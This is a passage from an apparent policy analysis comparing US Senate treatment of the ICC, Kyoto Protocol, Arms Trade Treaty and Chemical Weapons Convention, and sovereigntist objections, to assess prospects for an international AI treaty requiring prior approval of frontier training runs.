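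In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would try to dismantle the court, though only its members can legally dissolve it, as JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) points out. By August the sanctions had grown to cover nine of the eighteen judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former prosecutor and a staff member, according to the court's count in ABC57's *US sanctions ICC president and senior prosecutor*.

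On 9 October the administration sanctioned the court itself, a step that will cut it off from American banks, technology companies and the dollar. Eight allied governments, including Britain, Germany and Japan, objected jointly (Quell 2026, *'Piece by piece'*). Companies have until 7 April 2027 to end their dealings with the court. The State Department has presented those months as time for member states to address American concerns (Jimenez Martinez 2026, *Regret Is Not a Defence*). Three of the sanctioned judges are suing to overturn the executive order (MLex, *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

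The main US demand is that the court's powers apply only to citizens of member states, according to van den Berg (2026) in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*. Scheffer took the same demand to Rome. Diplomats told van den Berg they expected no agreement on reforms at the members' meeting that began on 30 November, although some would consider clarifying the rules for sitting heads of government. Seven countries have announced in the past year that they are leaving the court, and Chad cited the United States as a reason, according to ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026).

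Rubio argued that both American parties agree about the court but only Trump was willing to act, according to *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026). He is right that both parties object to the court, and Clinton put that objection in writing, but they disagree about sanctions. In January 2025, a bill to sanction the court got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed, because nearly every Democrat opposed it.

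### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries. The United States was to cut its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 7 percent below the 1990 level. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 percent and Japan 6 percent. Developing countries, including China and India, accepted no limits. Official forecasts put American carbon emissions at about a third above the 1990 level by 2010, so meeting the target would have meant emitting around 30 percent less than forecast.

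The Kyoto Protocol left each government to choose how to meet its emissions target, and expert teams would review the national reports. No international body would have entered an American power station or told its owner which fuel to burn. The protocol was much less intrusive than prior approval, although it would have affected far more of the economy.

American negotiators got most of what they wanted on how countries could meet their targets. They won a five-year average in place of a single target year, credit for forests that absorb carbon, and a target covering six gases together, so that countries could cut whichever was cheapest. Above all, they won emissions trading, which would let American companies pay for cheaper reductions abroad. Clinton had proposed only a return to the 1990 level, but they accepted a deeper cut. They also failed to get any emissions limits from developing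 countries. Delegates dropped even an article on voluntary limits after China, India and others opposed it.

#### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

The Senate had already told Clinton what it would require. On 25 July 1997, more than four months before the protocol existed, it passed Senate Resolution 98 by 95 votes to 0. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, had written it. The resolution advised the president not to sign any climate agreement that failed either of two tests:

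- If it set new limits for industrialised countries, it also had to set specific, scheduled limits for developing countries in the same compliance period.
- It must not cause serious harm to the American economy.

The resolution also asked that any such treaty come with a detailed account of its costs and the laws needed to carry it out. It expressed the Senate's opinion and did not bind the president, but it received 95 votes, far more than the 34 that can block a treaty.

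The Senate was less hostile to a climate treaty than the unanimous vote suggests. Senators who wanted one, such as John Kerry, voted yes because they read the resolution as advice to negotiators. Byrd explained on the Senate floor that China's first commitment could be modest and grow later, so long as it was binding. In 2001 he complained that the Bush administration was using his resolution as an excuse to abandon the talks. But even Byrd's mild version of the condition contradicted the terms of the talks. In Berlin in 1995, governments including the United States had agreed that this round would create no new commitments for developing countries.

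#### Lobbying, costs and China

The Global Climate Coalition, a group of oil, coal, car and electricity companies, campaigned against the treaty. In 1997 industry groups paid for an advertising campaign, budgeted at about $13 million, with the slogan that the treaty was "not global" and would not work. Labour unions, worried about mining and factory jobs, also opposed a one-sided treaty, which made it easier for Democrats to vote with Byrd.

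According to State Department notes that Greenpeace later obtained, an official was to thank the coalition at a June 2001 meeting and tell it that Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of its input. Officials often flatter visitors, so the notes are weak evidence that the coalition influenced his decision. The companies certainly had access, but they were lobbying a Senate in which nobody had voted for an agreement on Kyoto's terms, and it is hard to say how many votes the money changed.

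Government estimates of what the Kyoto Protocol would cost differed widely. In July 1998 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at $7 billion to $12 billion a year, with emission permits at $14 to $23 per ton of carbon. That October the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, estimated permit prices of $67 to $348 per ton. In its worst case, the economy in 2010 would be about 4 percent smaller than without the protocol. Most of the gap came from different assumptions about emissions trading. The White House assumed that American companies could buy cheap reductions around the world, including from developing countries, while the high estimates assumed that the United States would make nearly all its cuts at home.

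The objection to exempting China was therefore partly about cost. If China stayed out of the trading system, American companies would lose access to some of the cheapest permits while competing with Chinese factories that faced no limit. China emitted roughly 60 percent as much carbon dioxide as the United States in 1997, overtook it in about 2006 and now emits more than twice as much. The senators who worried in 1997 about leaving China out were right that its emissions would grow. Supporters of the exemption also had a fair argument, because industrialised countries had produced most of the carbon emissions to date and the average Chinese person emitted far less than the average American.

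Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol on 12 November 1998. Vice President Al Gore announced at the same time that the administration would not submit it to the Senate without meaningful participation by key developing countries, which never came. Congress also put language in spending bills to stop agencies from carrying out the protocol before the Senate approved it.

On 13 March 2001 Bush wrote to Hagel, Helms and two other Republican senators that he opposed Kyoto. He gave both of the Byrd-Hagel reasons, that the protocol exempted most of the world and would seriously harm the economy, and cited the 95-0 vote. He never sent the UN a letter like Bolton's, so the United States is still listed as an ordinary signatory. In 2002 he instead offered a voluntary goal of cutting emissions per dollar of economic output by 18 percent in ten years. The protocol took effect in 2005 without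 the United States. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, negotiators asked every country for a target but let each set its own.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty requires its parties to control the export of conventional weapons, from tanks and warships to rifles. Article 6 bans a transfer if the government knows the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, Article 7 requires officials to weigh the risk of serious abuses and refuse the export if that risk is overriding. The exporting state's own officials make all these decisions, and the treaty has a small secretariat and no inspectors. American export law already required nearly all of the controls in the treaty.

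In 2006 the Bush administration cast the only vote at the UN against starting work on an arms trade treaty. Barack Obama's administration joined the talks in 2009 on condition that they proceed by consensus, which gave the United States a veto over the text. Its negotiators used this leverage to keep ammunition out of the record-keeping rules and to get language about lawful gun ownership into the preamble. In July 2012 they asked for more time, which ended that round without a treaty. The day before it ended, 51 senators had written to Obama to oppose any text that affected Americans' gun rights.

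Consensus failed again in March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty. Supporters, now including the United States, took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3. Opponents at home noticed that the administration had accepted a majority vote after promising to insist on consensus.

#### The gun lobby's claims and the text

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun owners' lobby, led the opposition, presenting the treaty as a threat to the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. The text gives that claim very little support. Its operative articles deal with weapons that cross borders and contain no rule about who may own or buy a gun inside a country. The preamble affirms each state's right to regulate weapons "exclusively within its territory" under its own constitution and recognises lawful ownership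 for sport and recreation. The American Bar Association's Center for Human Rights concluded in February 2013 that the proposed treaty was consistent with the Second Amendment.

The claim about a gun registry had slightly more basis. Article 12 requires records of exports and encourages records of imports, which may include the "end users" of the weapons. The NRA warned that this could lead to a list of Americans who bought foreign guns, available to foreign governments. But the import records are optional, and federal law has restricted the creation of a national gun registry since 1986. Article 8 does require importing states, in accordance with their own laws, to give exporting states relevant information on request. Austria, for example, could ask who was going to receive a shipment of pistols, but it could also ask that without the treaty and refuse the export if it objected to the answer.

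Senate opponents of the Arms Trade Treaty made a better argument, about how the treaty might change. In October 2013, a bipartisan group of 50 senators wrote to Obama that they would oppose ratification. They pointed out that members could amend the treaty after six years, by a three-quarters vote if consensus failed. Under Article 20, an amendment applies only to states that accept it, so no majority could impose a new duty on the United States. The senators argued that amendments would still become a source of political and legal pressure. Because this is a prediction about politics, a treaty's drafters cannot disprove it by adding another article.

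On 23 March 2013, ten days before the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, the Senate voted 53 to 46 for an amendment by James Inhofe of Oklahoma to keep the United States out of it. The amendment was part of a budget resolution and had no legal force. All 45 Republicans and eight Democrats supported it. The 46 votes against it were 21 fewer than the 67 needed to approve ratification.

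Kerry, by then secretary of state, signed the treaty on 25 September 2013 anyway. Obama did not send it to the Senate until 9 December 2016, a month after Trump's election, when a Republican Senate had no reason to consider it. In April 2019, Trump announced at the NRA's annual meeting that he was withdrawing US support for the treaty, and he signed a message on stage asking the Senate to send it back. In July 2019 his administration notified the UN that the United States did not intend to join. A White House fact sheet mentioned the approaching date for amendments and the absence of Russia and China. China joined in July 2020, and Biden did not reverse Trump's decision.

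### Which treaty supports which objection

| | Rome Statute (ICC) | Kyoto Protocol | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US signature | 31 December 2000 | 12 November 1998 | 25 September 2013 |
| Early sign from the Senate | Opposition from the committee chairman | 95–0 resolution, July 1997 | 53–46 amendment, March 2013 |
| Sent to the Senate | Never | Never | December 2016 |
| Senate vote on consent | None | None | None |
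| President's refusal | May 2002 | March 2001 | April 2019 |
| Notice to the UN of intent not to join | May 2002 | None | July 2019 |
| In force without the US since | July 2002 | February 2005 | December 2014 |

The Senate never voted on whether to consent to any of these treaties. Nonbinding votes showed presidents that it would reject Kyoto and the Arms Trade Treaty, and the president who signed the ICC treaty did not want a vote on it. In all three cases the signature had little practical value, because the president who signed could not get 67 votes and his successor could disown the signature without anyone's approval.

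**Authority over Americans.** Only the ICC has direct power over individual Americans, and it has drawn the most lasting hostility of the three. Requiring prior approval of AI training runs would raise the same objection in a stronger form. The ICC can prosecute an American soldier only after an alleged atrocity abroad, and only if American courts fail to act. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, an inspector could stop a company in Texas that had done nothing wrong, before any American court or agency had acted. Letting national authorities act first helps, but it did not overcome American objections to the ICC. The Arms Trade Treaty suggests that opponents can win with this objection even when a treaty gives no one such authority.

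Kyoto's lesson about unequal burdens between rivals is the easiest to apply. A treaty that limited American training runs but not Chinese ones would fail the first Byrd-Hagel test, probably by a similar margin. The institute's draft applies the same limits to both countries. Equal limits can still burden one side more, however, and a ban on frontier training would do more harm to whichever country had more chips and a bigger lead. Senators would also ask whether China was violating the limits at secret sites, a question that hardly arose over Kyoto because Kyoto set no limits on China's emissions.

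The fear that a treaty would later expand had political force against both the ICC and the Arms Trade Treaty, but only a weak legal basis. When the ICC's members defined the crime of aggression in 2010, they exempted citizens of non-member states, which Scheffer had feared they would not do. Amendments to the Arms Trade Treaty bind only the states that accept them. The objection would be stronger against an AI treaty, which would have to plan for expansion because cheaper training methods would force the international body to keep lowering its limits. The American veto on the institute's proposed Council would protect the government against new rules, but companies would still have to worry that a future president might agree to them.

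These three treaties differ from an AI treaty in what the United States stood to gain. It already had courts for war criminals and controls on arms exports, so joining the ICC or the Arms Trade Treaty would have changed little at home. Kyoto's benefits were spread over the whole world and several generations. A verified AI treaty would restrain a rival's most powerful technology, which is closer to what senators got from New START. That gives senators a reason to accept foreign inspectors that they did not have for joining the ICC, but only if they think a Chinese superintelligence could threaten the country within years.

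Other governments also needed the United States less for these treaties than they would for an AI treaty. The delegates at Rome could outvote Scheffer and create the court anyway, and all three treaties took effect without the United States. An AI treaty would be close to worthless without the country that hosts many of the leading developers, so China and other governments would have a strong motive to offer terms that the Senate could accept. They would also have good reason to ask for more than an American signature before shutting down any of their own data centres.

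## The sovereigntist case against international authority, and the replies

Sovereigntism is the view that international bodies should not hold authority over matters Americans decide through their own constitution and elections. Some opponents of the International Criminal Court and the Arms Trade Treaty would have rejected any version of either on these grounds. Better drafting can't fully resolve this objection, though it can resolve many others.

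### From Bricker to Trump

The modern sovereigntist position grew out of a dispute over migratory birds. Federal courts had ruled that Congress could not regulate hunting them because the Constitution left the subject to the states. The United States then made a treaty to protect birds that crossed the Canadian border, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld that law. By making a treaty, the president and two thirds of the Senate had apparently given Congress a new power.

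Three decades later John Bricker, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposed a constitutional amendment to stop this. His January 1953 version had 63 co-sponsors. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Bricker Amendment*, it would have prevented treaties from overriding citizens' rights or changing domestic law without an act of Congress, and put the same limits on executive agreements. It would also have forbidden treaties that let an international organisation supervise or control matters within America's domestic jurisdiction. A Senate committee soon dropped that clause. If the clause had become part of the Constitution, prior approval would almost certainly be unconstitutional today.

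Bricker's supporters had different motives. Many Republicans resented the Yalta agreement of 1945, which Franklin Roosevelt had made with Stalin and Churchill on his own authority. Others thought UN human rights treaties would override the Bill of Rights, and segregationists feared that those treaties would force the South to desegregate. President Eisenhower opposed the amendment, though 45 of the 48 Republican senators had co-sponsored it. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that in July 1953 he said he would back an amendment stating that treaties can't override the Constitution if it would "quiet fears". He thought the Constitution already took precedence over treaties.

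In February 1954 the Senate rejected Bricker's text by 50 votes to 42. Walter George, a Georgia Democrat, offered a milder substitute that required legislation for executive agreements but not for treaties, according to American Foreign Relations' *The Constitution*. It won 60 votes to 31, one short of the two thirds it needed. Three years later, in *Reid v. Covert*, the Supreme Court ruled that international agreements can't override the Bill of Rights, and the campaign faded. A Department of Justice (1953) statement on the amendment had predicted that such disputes would return "every generation or so", whenever someone applied the treaty power to new facts.

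Jesse Helms revived the argument on 20 January 2000, when he became the first legislator to address the UN Security Council. He brought an offer from Congress, worked out with then-Senator Joe Biden, to pay the UN $926 million if it carried out agreed reforms. In his *Address to the United Nations Security Council* (Helms, 2000), he argued that the American government's policies get their legitimacy only from the consent of the American people. He said that the Senate had approved the UN Charter without ceding "one syllable of American sovereignty", and that Congress could override any treaty with an ordinary law. He warned that the United States would eventually leave a UN that tried to impose its authority, but he also expressed support for UN work including peacekeeping, humanitarian relief and weapons inspections.

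The same year, Bolton (2000), in *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?*, divided the debate into "Americanists" like himself and "Globalists". He complained that the Globalists had been gaining ground in human rights, labour, health and the environment while the Americanists paid little attention, and that this had reduced popular sovereignty and the country's freedom of action. Two years later, he wrote the letter disowning the Rome Statute.

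Jeremy Rabkin, a political scientist then at Cornell, supplied much of the theory. His *Law Without Nations?* (2005) argues that constitutional government needs a sovereign state, because some authority must have the final word on what the law is and must answer to a particular people for it. *The Case for Sovereignty* (2004) argues that American independence is also good for the rest of the world. Rabkin thought the United States was strong and rich enough to stay out of agreements it disliked, since other countries wanted access to its markets and would adapt. That argument works much better for trade or human rights than for AI, because access to American markets would give China a reason to accommodate the United States but would not protect Americans from a Chinese superintelligence.

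The label "new sovereigntists" came from a critic, Spiro, whose paper *The New Sovereigntists* (2000) described their position as "international law a la carte" and accused them of using sovereignty as a catch-all excuse to avoid debating treaties on their merits. The scholars he criticised answered that a country's consent means little if it can't also refuse, which seems right. Spiro expected economic globalisation to bring the United States into line anyway, and predicted that foreign pressure would help end the execution of juvenile offenders. The Supreme Court did ban those executions in 2005, and mentioned world opinion in its ruling. But the United States still hasn't joined the International Criminal Court and is now sanctioning it, so Spiro's broader forecast looks wrong so far.

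Sovereigntism is now close to official policy. Bolton became Donald Trump's national security adviser in 2018, and that September Trump told the UN that America would never surrender its sovereignty to "an unelected, unaccountable, global bureaucracy". Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy calls the nation-state the world's fundamental political unit, and the United States has since announced its withdrawal from dozens of international organisations. Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, describes a clash between a "global first" approach and one that treats the nation-state as the foundation of legitimate authority.

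Bricker, as a sovereigntist, wanted to restrain presidents who made deals without Congress, while Trump relies on a president's freedom to make and break them. If Trump agreed to AI limits with Xi Jinping on his own authority, a follower of Bricker would have grounds to object even if the terms were good.

### Officials whom American voters cannot remove

The accountability argument is probably the best known of the four main sovereigntist arguments:

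1. People should be able to remove, at least indirectly, the officials who govern them.
2. American voters can't remove the officials of an international body.
3. So those officials should not govern Americans.

The usual reply is that Americans consent through the people they elect, who approve the treaty, instruct the American representative, and can withdraw the country later. *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (2008), by Yale law professor Oona Hathaway, argues that a state exercises its sovereignty when it freely delegates a power. Time's *Why U.N. Got an Earful From Jesse Helms* reports that the French ambassador made a similar point after Helms's speech, reminding him that the UN consists of its member states.

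In a 2004 article on whether world politics has a "democratic deficit", the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued that critics should compare international bodies with real democracies, which leave many decisions to unelected judges, central bankers and regulators. American voters can't remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, for example. If the first premise required a direct vote on every powerful official, it would also rule out much of the American government.

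The comparison with the Federal Reserve is limited because Congress can rewrite the Fed's powers next year by an ordinary majority, while changing an international body's powers usually requires other governments to agree. A Senate that consents to a treaty in 2029 also binds people who will first vote in 2040, and the only remedy those voters fully control is withdrawal. The reply therefore works well only if the United States can leave without unacceptable consequences.

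The sovereigntist case also depends heavily on which body is involved. Asked by the Federalist Society whether the world needs more global governance, Hathaway (2022) answers that global governance "is not one thing" and mentions bodies as different as the International Criminal Court, NATO and the International Coffee Organization. Bolton agreed on this much, writing in a 2016 column that the Center for Freedom and Prosperity quotes that it makes no sense to treat international bodies interchangeably.

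### Treaties that bypass the Constitution

The constitutional argument comes straight from the Bricker debate:

1. The Constitution reserves some powers to the states, protects individual rights, and can be changed only by a demanding amendment process.
2. A treaty can give the federal government powers it lacked, or contain vague promises that later limit Americans' rights.
3. So treaties can change the constitutional order without an amendment.

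The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, prohibits discrimination on grounds including "status". Jack Goldsmith, a law professor whom Spiro quotes, asked whether that would cover age, weight, beauty or intelligence. Spiro answered that "equal protection" in the American Constitution was just as vague until the Supreme Court gave it a meaning. But American judges interpreted that phrase, and sovereigntists worry about who would interpret the treaty.

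*Reid v. Covert* already settles the rights half of the argument, at least under American law, and the Senate can also attach conditions to a treaty. When the United States joined the Covenant in 1992, the Senate reserved the right to execute juvenile offenders and declared that the treaty's main provisions would not be enforceable in American courts without further legislation. Harold Koh, a legal scholar who later became the State Department's legal adviser, explained in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997) that international rules gain force inside a country when governments and private groups argue over what a rule means, and legislatures, courts and agencies then build it into domestic law. On this account, international rules take effect in the United States mainly through American institutions, which can change or reject them.

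These replies do not answer the federalism half of the sovereigntist case. The Supreme Court has never overruled *Missouri v. Holland*, so a treaty can still, in principle, support a federal law that Congress could not otherwise pass.

### Americans comply while rivals cheat

The third argument matters most in any agreement with China:

1. The United States mostly keeps its treaty promises, because courts, journalists and opposition politicians would expose a violation.
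2. Authoritarian rivals can break theirs in secret.
3. So a treaty with equal terms leaves the United States worse off.

Spiro replied that nobody repeals the law against murder just because some people commit it. This is a weak answer, because a state that breaks a treaty often faces nothing comparable to the police.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes offered a better reply in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that states usually break treaties because the terms are unclear, because they lack the means to comply, or because change takes time, and only occasionally because they planned to cheat. Regular reporting, technical help and pressure on states to explain themselves therefore tend to work better than punishment. They also thought the meaning of sovereignty had changed, so that a modern state exercises it mainly by being a member in good standing of the bodies that govern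 international affairs.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a serious problem with this account in a 1996 article. They suggested that compliance looks high because most treaties require governments to do little more than they would have done anyway. A treaty that requires a real sacrifice gives governments more reason to cheat, so it needs real enforcement. Halting frontier AI development would be an enormous sacrifice, so the Chayeses' optimism is a poor guide to an AI treaty. Koh's theory doesn't help much either, because the process he describes depends on independent courts and open argument. Both are far stronger in the United States than in China, which supports the sovereigntists' first premise.

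The best reply is that a treaty can rely on verification and reciprocity instead of goodwill. Each side inspects the other, and if one stops complying, the other can stop too. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States withheld data and refused Russian inspections. Reciprocity kept the United States from being bound alone, but it did not preserve the inspections. Under an AI treaty, reciprocity would protect the United States only if inspectors caught cheating before it produced a decisive lead.

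### Bodies that acquire new powers

Sovereigntists also worry about what a body will become after the Senate has approved it:

1. The staff and judges of an international body interpret its powers, and they have reasons to interpret them broadly.
2. Member governments find it hard to reverse an interpretation once others rely on it.
3. So a country that accepts a modest body may end up under a much stronger one.

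Defenders of international bodies point to amendment rules and vetoes, which let governments refuse new obligations. The history of the World Trade Organization (WTO) partly supports both sides. Its members created an Appellate Body in 1995 to hear appeals in trade disputes. Administrations of both American parties later complained that its judges were creating obligations governments had never accepted. New appointments needed consensus, which allowed the first Trump administration to block them, and by December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear a case.

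The veto stopped the rulings the United States disliked, but it took more than twenty years and also ended appeals that American exporters might have won. A veto lets a government block a specific proposed amendment, but it is a very imprecise way to limit a power that has grown through a long series of individual decisions.

### Principle, cost and particular treaties

Some people invoke sovereignty without being sovereigntists on principle. One way to tell is whether they would still object if an American agency imposed the same limits on Americans. A coal company that opposed the Kyoto Protocol because of the cost would still object, whereas someone who opposed the International Criminal Court because foreign judges might try American soldiers would not have that objection to an American court martial.

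Trade is a harder test because, as Spiro noticed, the new sovereigntists accepted trade agreements. He concluded that they did so because they thought the agreements served American interests. That may be true of some politicians, but there is also a principled explanation. A WTO panel can find that an American law breaks the rules and let other countries raise tariffs in response, but it can't strike the law down. In 2004, for example, Congress repealed a tax break for exporters after the WTO had ruled against it and the European Union had begun to retaliate, but it could have kept the tax break and accepted the tariffs.

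In *Against Global Governance in the WTO* (2004), McGinnis and Movsesian attacked a proposal to widen the WTO's role, which they saw as a call for world government. The two law professors had earlier defended the WTO's rules against trade discrimination, because those rules help voters resist lobbies that want protection from imports. Their opposition to giving the organisation broader regulatory power is therefore hard to explain as simple hostility to the treaty.

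Bolton's record on arms control shows a similar pattern. He helped negotiate the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which required the United States and Russia to make large cuts in their deployed strategic warheads, to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. The treaty gave no independent body any authority, and either side could withdraw on three months' notice. The Senate approved it 95–0. Helms's support for weapons inspections is weaker evidence, because the inspections he supported were in Iraq, not the United States.

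Anderson (2009), in *Does Anyone Really Want a Parliament of Man?*, offers a constructive version of this position. He favours democratic sovereignty combined with "robust multilateralism among sovereigns", in which states cooperate closely without building institutions meant to replace them. An AI agreement that committed the United States and China to enforce matching limits on their own companies could fit that description, but one that required prior approval by an international body could not.

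In *The Sovereignty Wars* (2018), Stewart Patrick, a critic of the new sovereigntists then at the Council on Foreign Relations, tries to make the disagreement more manageable. He separates sovereignty into authority (the supremacy of the Constitution), autonomy (freedom to choose one's own policies) and influence (the ability to affect what happens abroad). In his account, countries can strike "sovereignty bargains", giving up some autonomy to gain influence. A hostile essay in the Claremont Review of Books disputed that sovereignty can be divided and traded this way.

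The distinction is still useful for an AI treaty. If the United States promised to cap its training runs in return for a verified Chinese cap, it would give up some autonomy and gain influence over Chinese AI. Many sovereigntists might accept that trade. If a foreign inspector could overrule the American government about a company in Texas, the treaty would also cede authority, which sovereigntists think should never be traded. Many senators will hold a mixture of these views, and some will invoke principle to bargain for better terms, so a president seeking 11 Republican votes would need to find out which objection each senator has.

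### When the body can stop a company's training run

Prior approval makes the accountability argument much stronger. Most treaty bodies deal with governments, but here an official would decide whether a named company could start a particular project. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, a Chinese inspector accountable to Beijing could refuse approval. Sovereigntists would consider that worse than a refusal by an international civil servant who answers to nobody in particular. The right to withdraw would also be less useful, since a country that left would lose its large chip clusters. Reducing the penalty for withdrawal would address this objection, but China would then worry that the United States would leave as soon as it suited them.

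Supporters of a treaty can use the accountability argument in its favor. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the institute believes, a Chinese developer could make a decision that kills Americans, and no American can vote that developer out. A sovereigntist can answer that being endangered by foreigners is different from being governed by them, and that the remedy is deterrence and American law. How convincing that answer is depends largely on whether deterrence would work against a secret training project.

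The constitutional argument is mostly weaker against an AI treaty. Training a commercial AI model is large-scale interstate business, which Congress can already regulate. Unlike the bird treaty, an AI treaty would therefore not need to give Congress new power over the states. The difficult constitutional question is whether Congress may delegate part of its power to foreign officials.

Prior approval would be unusually good protection against cheating at declared sites, since American inspectors would have to agree before a Chinese run could start, but it would do nothing about undeclared ones. A large hidden cluster could pass the draft's ban threshold within hours, too quickly for anyone to catch the run in progress. Even a run a thousand times the threshold would take only about four months on 100,000 H100 chips. Inspectors would have to find the hidden chips, so the permits' value would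 depend on how well the two countries know where the chips are.

AI strengthens the argument about growing powers more than any other except the one about accountability. An AI body would need discretion to keep tightening its limits, and its powers could also grow without any change to the written rules. For example, an inspector could hold up one company's training run until it agrees to an extra safety test. The next company might run the same test in advance to avoid the delay, and after two years every developer might treat it as compulsory. An American veto on the council would not prevent this, because no new rule would have come up for a vote.

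## Treaties that let international inspectors into American companies

American companies already admit international inspectors under two agreements, one on chemical weapons and one on nuclear energy. In 2001 the United States refused a third, which would have sent inspectors into drug and biotechnology companies to look for biological weapons. These are the closest precedents for an AI treaty, because each provided for foreign officials to enter private firms that had done nothing wrong and had secrets to protect.

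### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Some ingredients of nerve gas and mustard gas also go into ordinary products such as pesticides and ink, so a ban that covered only armies would be easy to evade. Companies that handle large amounts of these chemicals therefore have to report what they produce and accept inspections by the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague.

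The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains agents with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. In routine inspections, the OPCW checks whether a declared plant matches its paperwork. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) explains that each country's yearly limit for Schedule 3 plants and those making other organic chemicals is three inspections plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such plants would get at most eight inspections a year.

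Challenge inspections are much more intrusive, because any member that suspects a violation can request one at any site in another member's territory. The inspected government can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, a practice called managed access, but it has no right under the convention to refuse the visit.

The treaty itself bans chemical weapons. A laboratory that wants to make more than a tiny amount of a Schedule 1 agent, say for medical research, needs approval from its own government. The OPCW then inspects the laboratory, but it doesn't issue licenses.

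#### Why the chemical industry wanted it

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members had more than 90 percent of American capacity for basic chemicals, helped write the inspection rules and tested them in seven trial inspections at real plants. Its president, Fred Webber, told senators that the industry had at first shared many of the critics' worries but had concluded that the treaty did not threaten American business. These details come from *Industry, business support CWC*, a White House fact sheet that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online. The fact sheet was advocacy, but the support it described was real, and the main drug and biotechnology associations backed the treaty too.

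The White House expected the convention to cover fewer than 2,000 firms, over 90 percent of which would only have to fill in a two-page form each year. About 140 would face routine inspections. The convention restricts trade with countries that don't join, and the manufacturers estimated that staying out would put $500 million to $600 million of trade a year at risk.

Other governments could make that threat because the convention was going to take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. American AI companies would be much harder to threaten this way, since an AI treaty could hardly take effect without them.

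#### Helms and the vote

The Senate first planned to vote on the treaty in 1996. The Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* recommended consent with 7 conditions and 11 declarations, but the Clinton administration pulled the treaty from the floor that September after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, objected. The treaty went back to the committee, whose chairman, Jesse Helms, was slow to release it. He thought that nobody could verify it, that it would expose American firms to spies, and that the most dangerous governments would cheat or stay out. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that the treaty's promise of cooperation in peaceful chemistry could also spread weapons technology, much as the Atoms for Peace programme had done with nuclear reactors.

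Helms also wanted things unrelated to chemical weapons. For years he had been trying to fold the independent agencies for arms control and public diplomacy into the State Department. On 18 April 1997 Clinton announced that he would do this, and Helms let the treaty go to the Senate floor. Joe Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, had meanwhile negotiated the terms of consent with Helms. They agreed on 28 conditions and left five more for the full Senate to decide.

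According to the Arms Control Association, supporters called those five "killer" conditions because they would have stopped the president from ratifying the treaty. One would have made the United States wait for Russia. Another would have required the president to reject inspectors from certain countries. The Senate removed all five on 24 April and then approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted yes.

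That is a much larger share of Republicans than an AI treaty would need from the next Senate. But the convention had unusual advantages. Ronald Reagan's administration had negotiated for it, and George H. W. Bush's had signed it. Congress had also ordered the army to destroy the American stockpile, so the treaty required the country to give up weapons it was already planning to destroy.

#### What the 28 conditions did

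The convention forbids reservations to its articles, so the Senate put its demands into conditions that bind the president. In its resolution, the U.S. Senate (1997) also advised against consenting to any future treaty that bars reservations. Drafters of an AI treaty might want to bar reservations so that neither side could exempt itself, but senators could cite the resolution to oppose this.

Several of the other conditions would probably reappear in some form:

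- The president must send every amendment to the Senate as a new treaty.
- If someone proposes adding a chemical to the schedules, the president must tell the Foreign Relations Committee within 10 days, report on the likely effect on industry, and consult the Senate on whether to object.
- If an OPCW employee leaks an American company's secrets and the OPCW won't waive that person's immunity, the United States withholds half its yearly contribution.
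- Nothing in the convention requires action that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States."
- If another member's serious violation lasts more than a year, the president must ask the Senate whether to stay in.

The condition on new chemicals is the closest precedent for an AI treaty, whose technical limits would change often. Senators accepted that experts could update a list without another two-thirds vote, as long as the Senate was told first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft allows immediate emergency changes to its computing thresholds, which would leave very little time to notify the Senate.

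The resolution also records that American intelligence agencies had a "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor compliance. Similar doubts contributed to the Senate's rejection of the test ban two years later. The Senate could accept this uncertainty in 1997 because undetected cheating by others would not have changed what the United States did with its own chemical weapons. A country that had stopped training frontier models would have far more to lose from another country's hidden violation.

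### The law that let the inspectors in

After ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States still needed a statute and then regulations before inspectors could enter American plants. Congress passed the statute in October 1998 as part of a large spending bill. Commercial plants hosted their first inspections in 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. The statute's text, *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation* (1998), shows how much protection Congress wanted for the companies.

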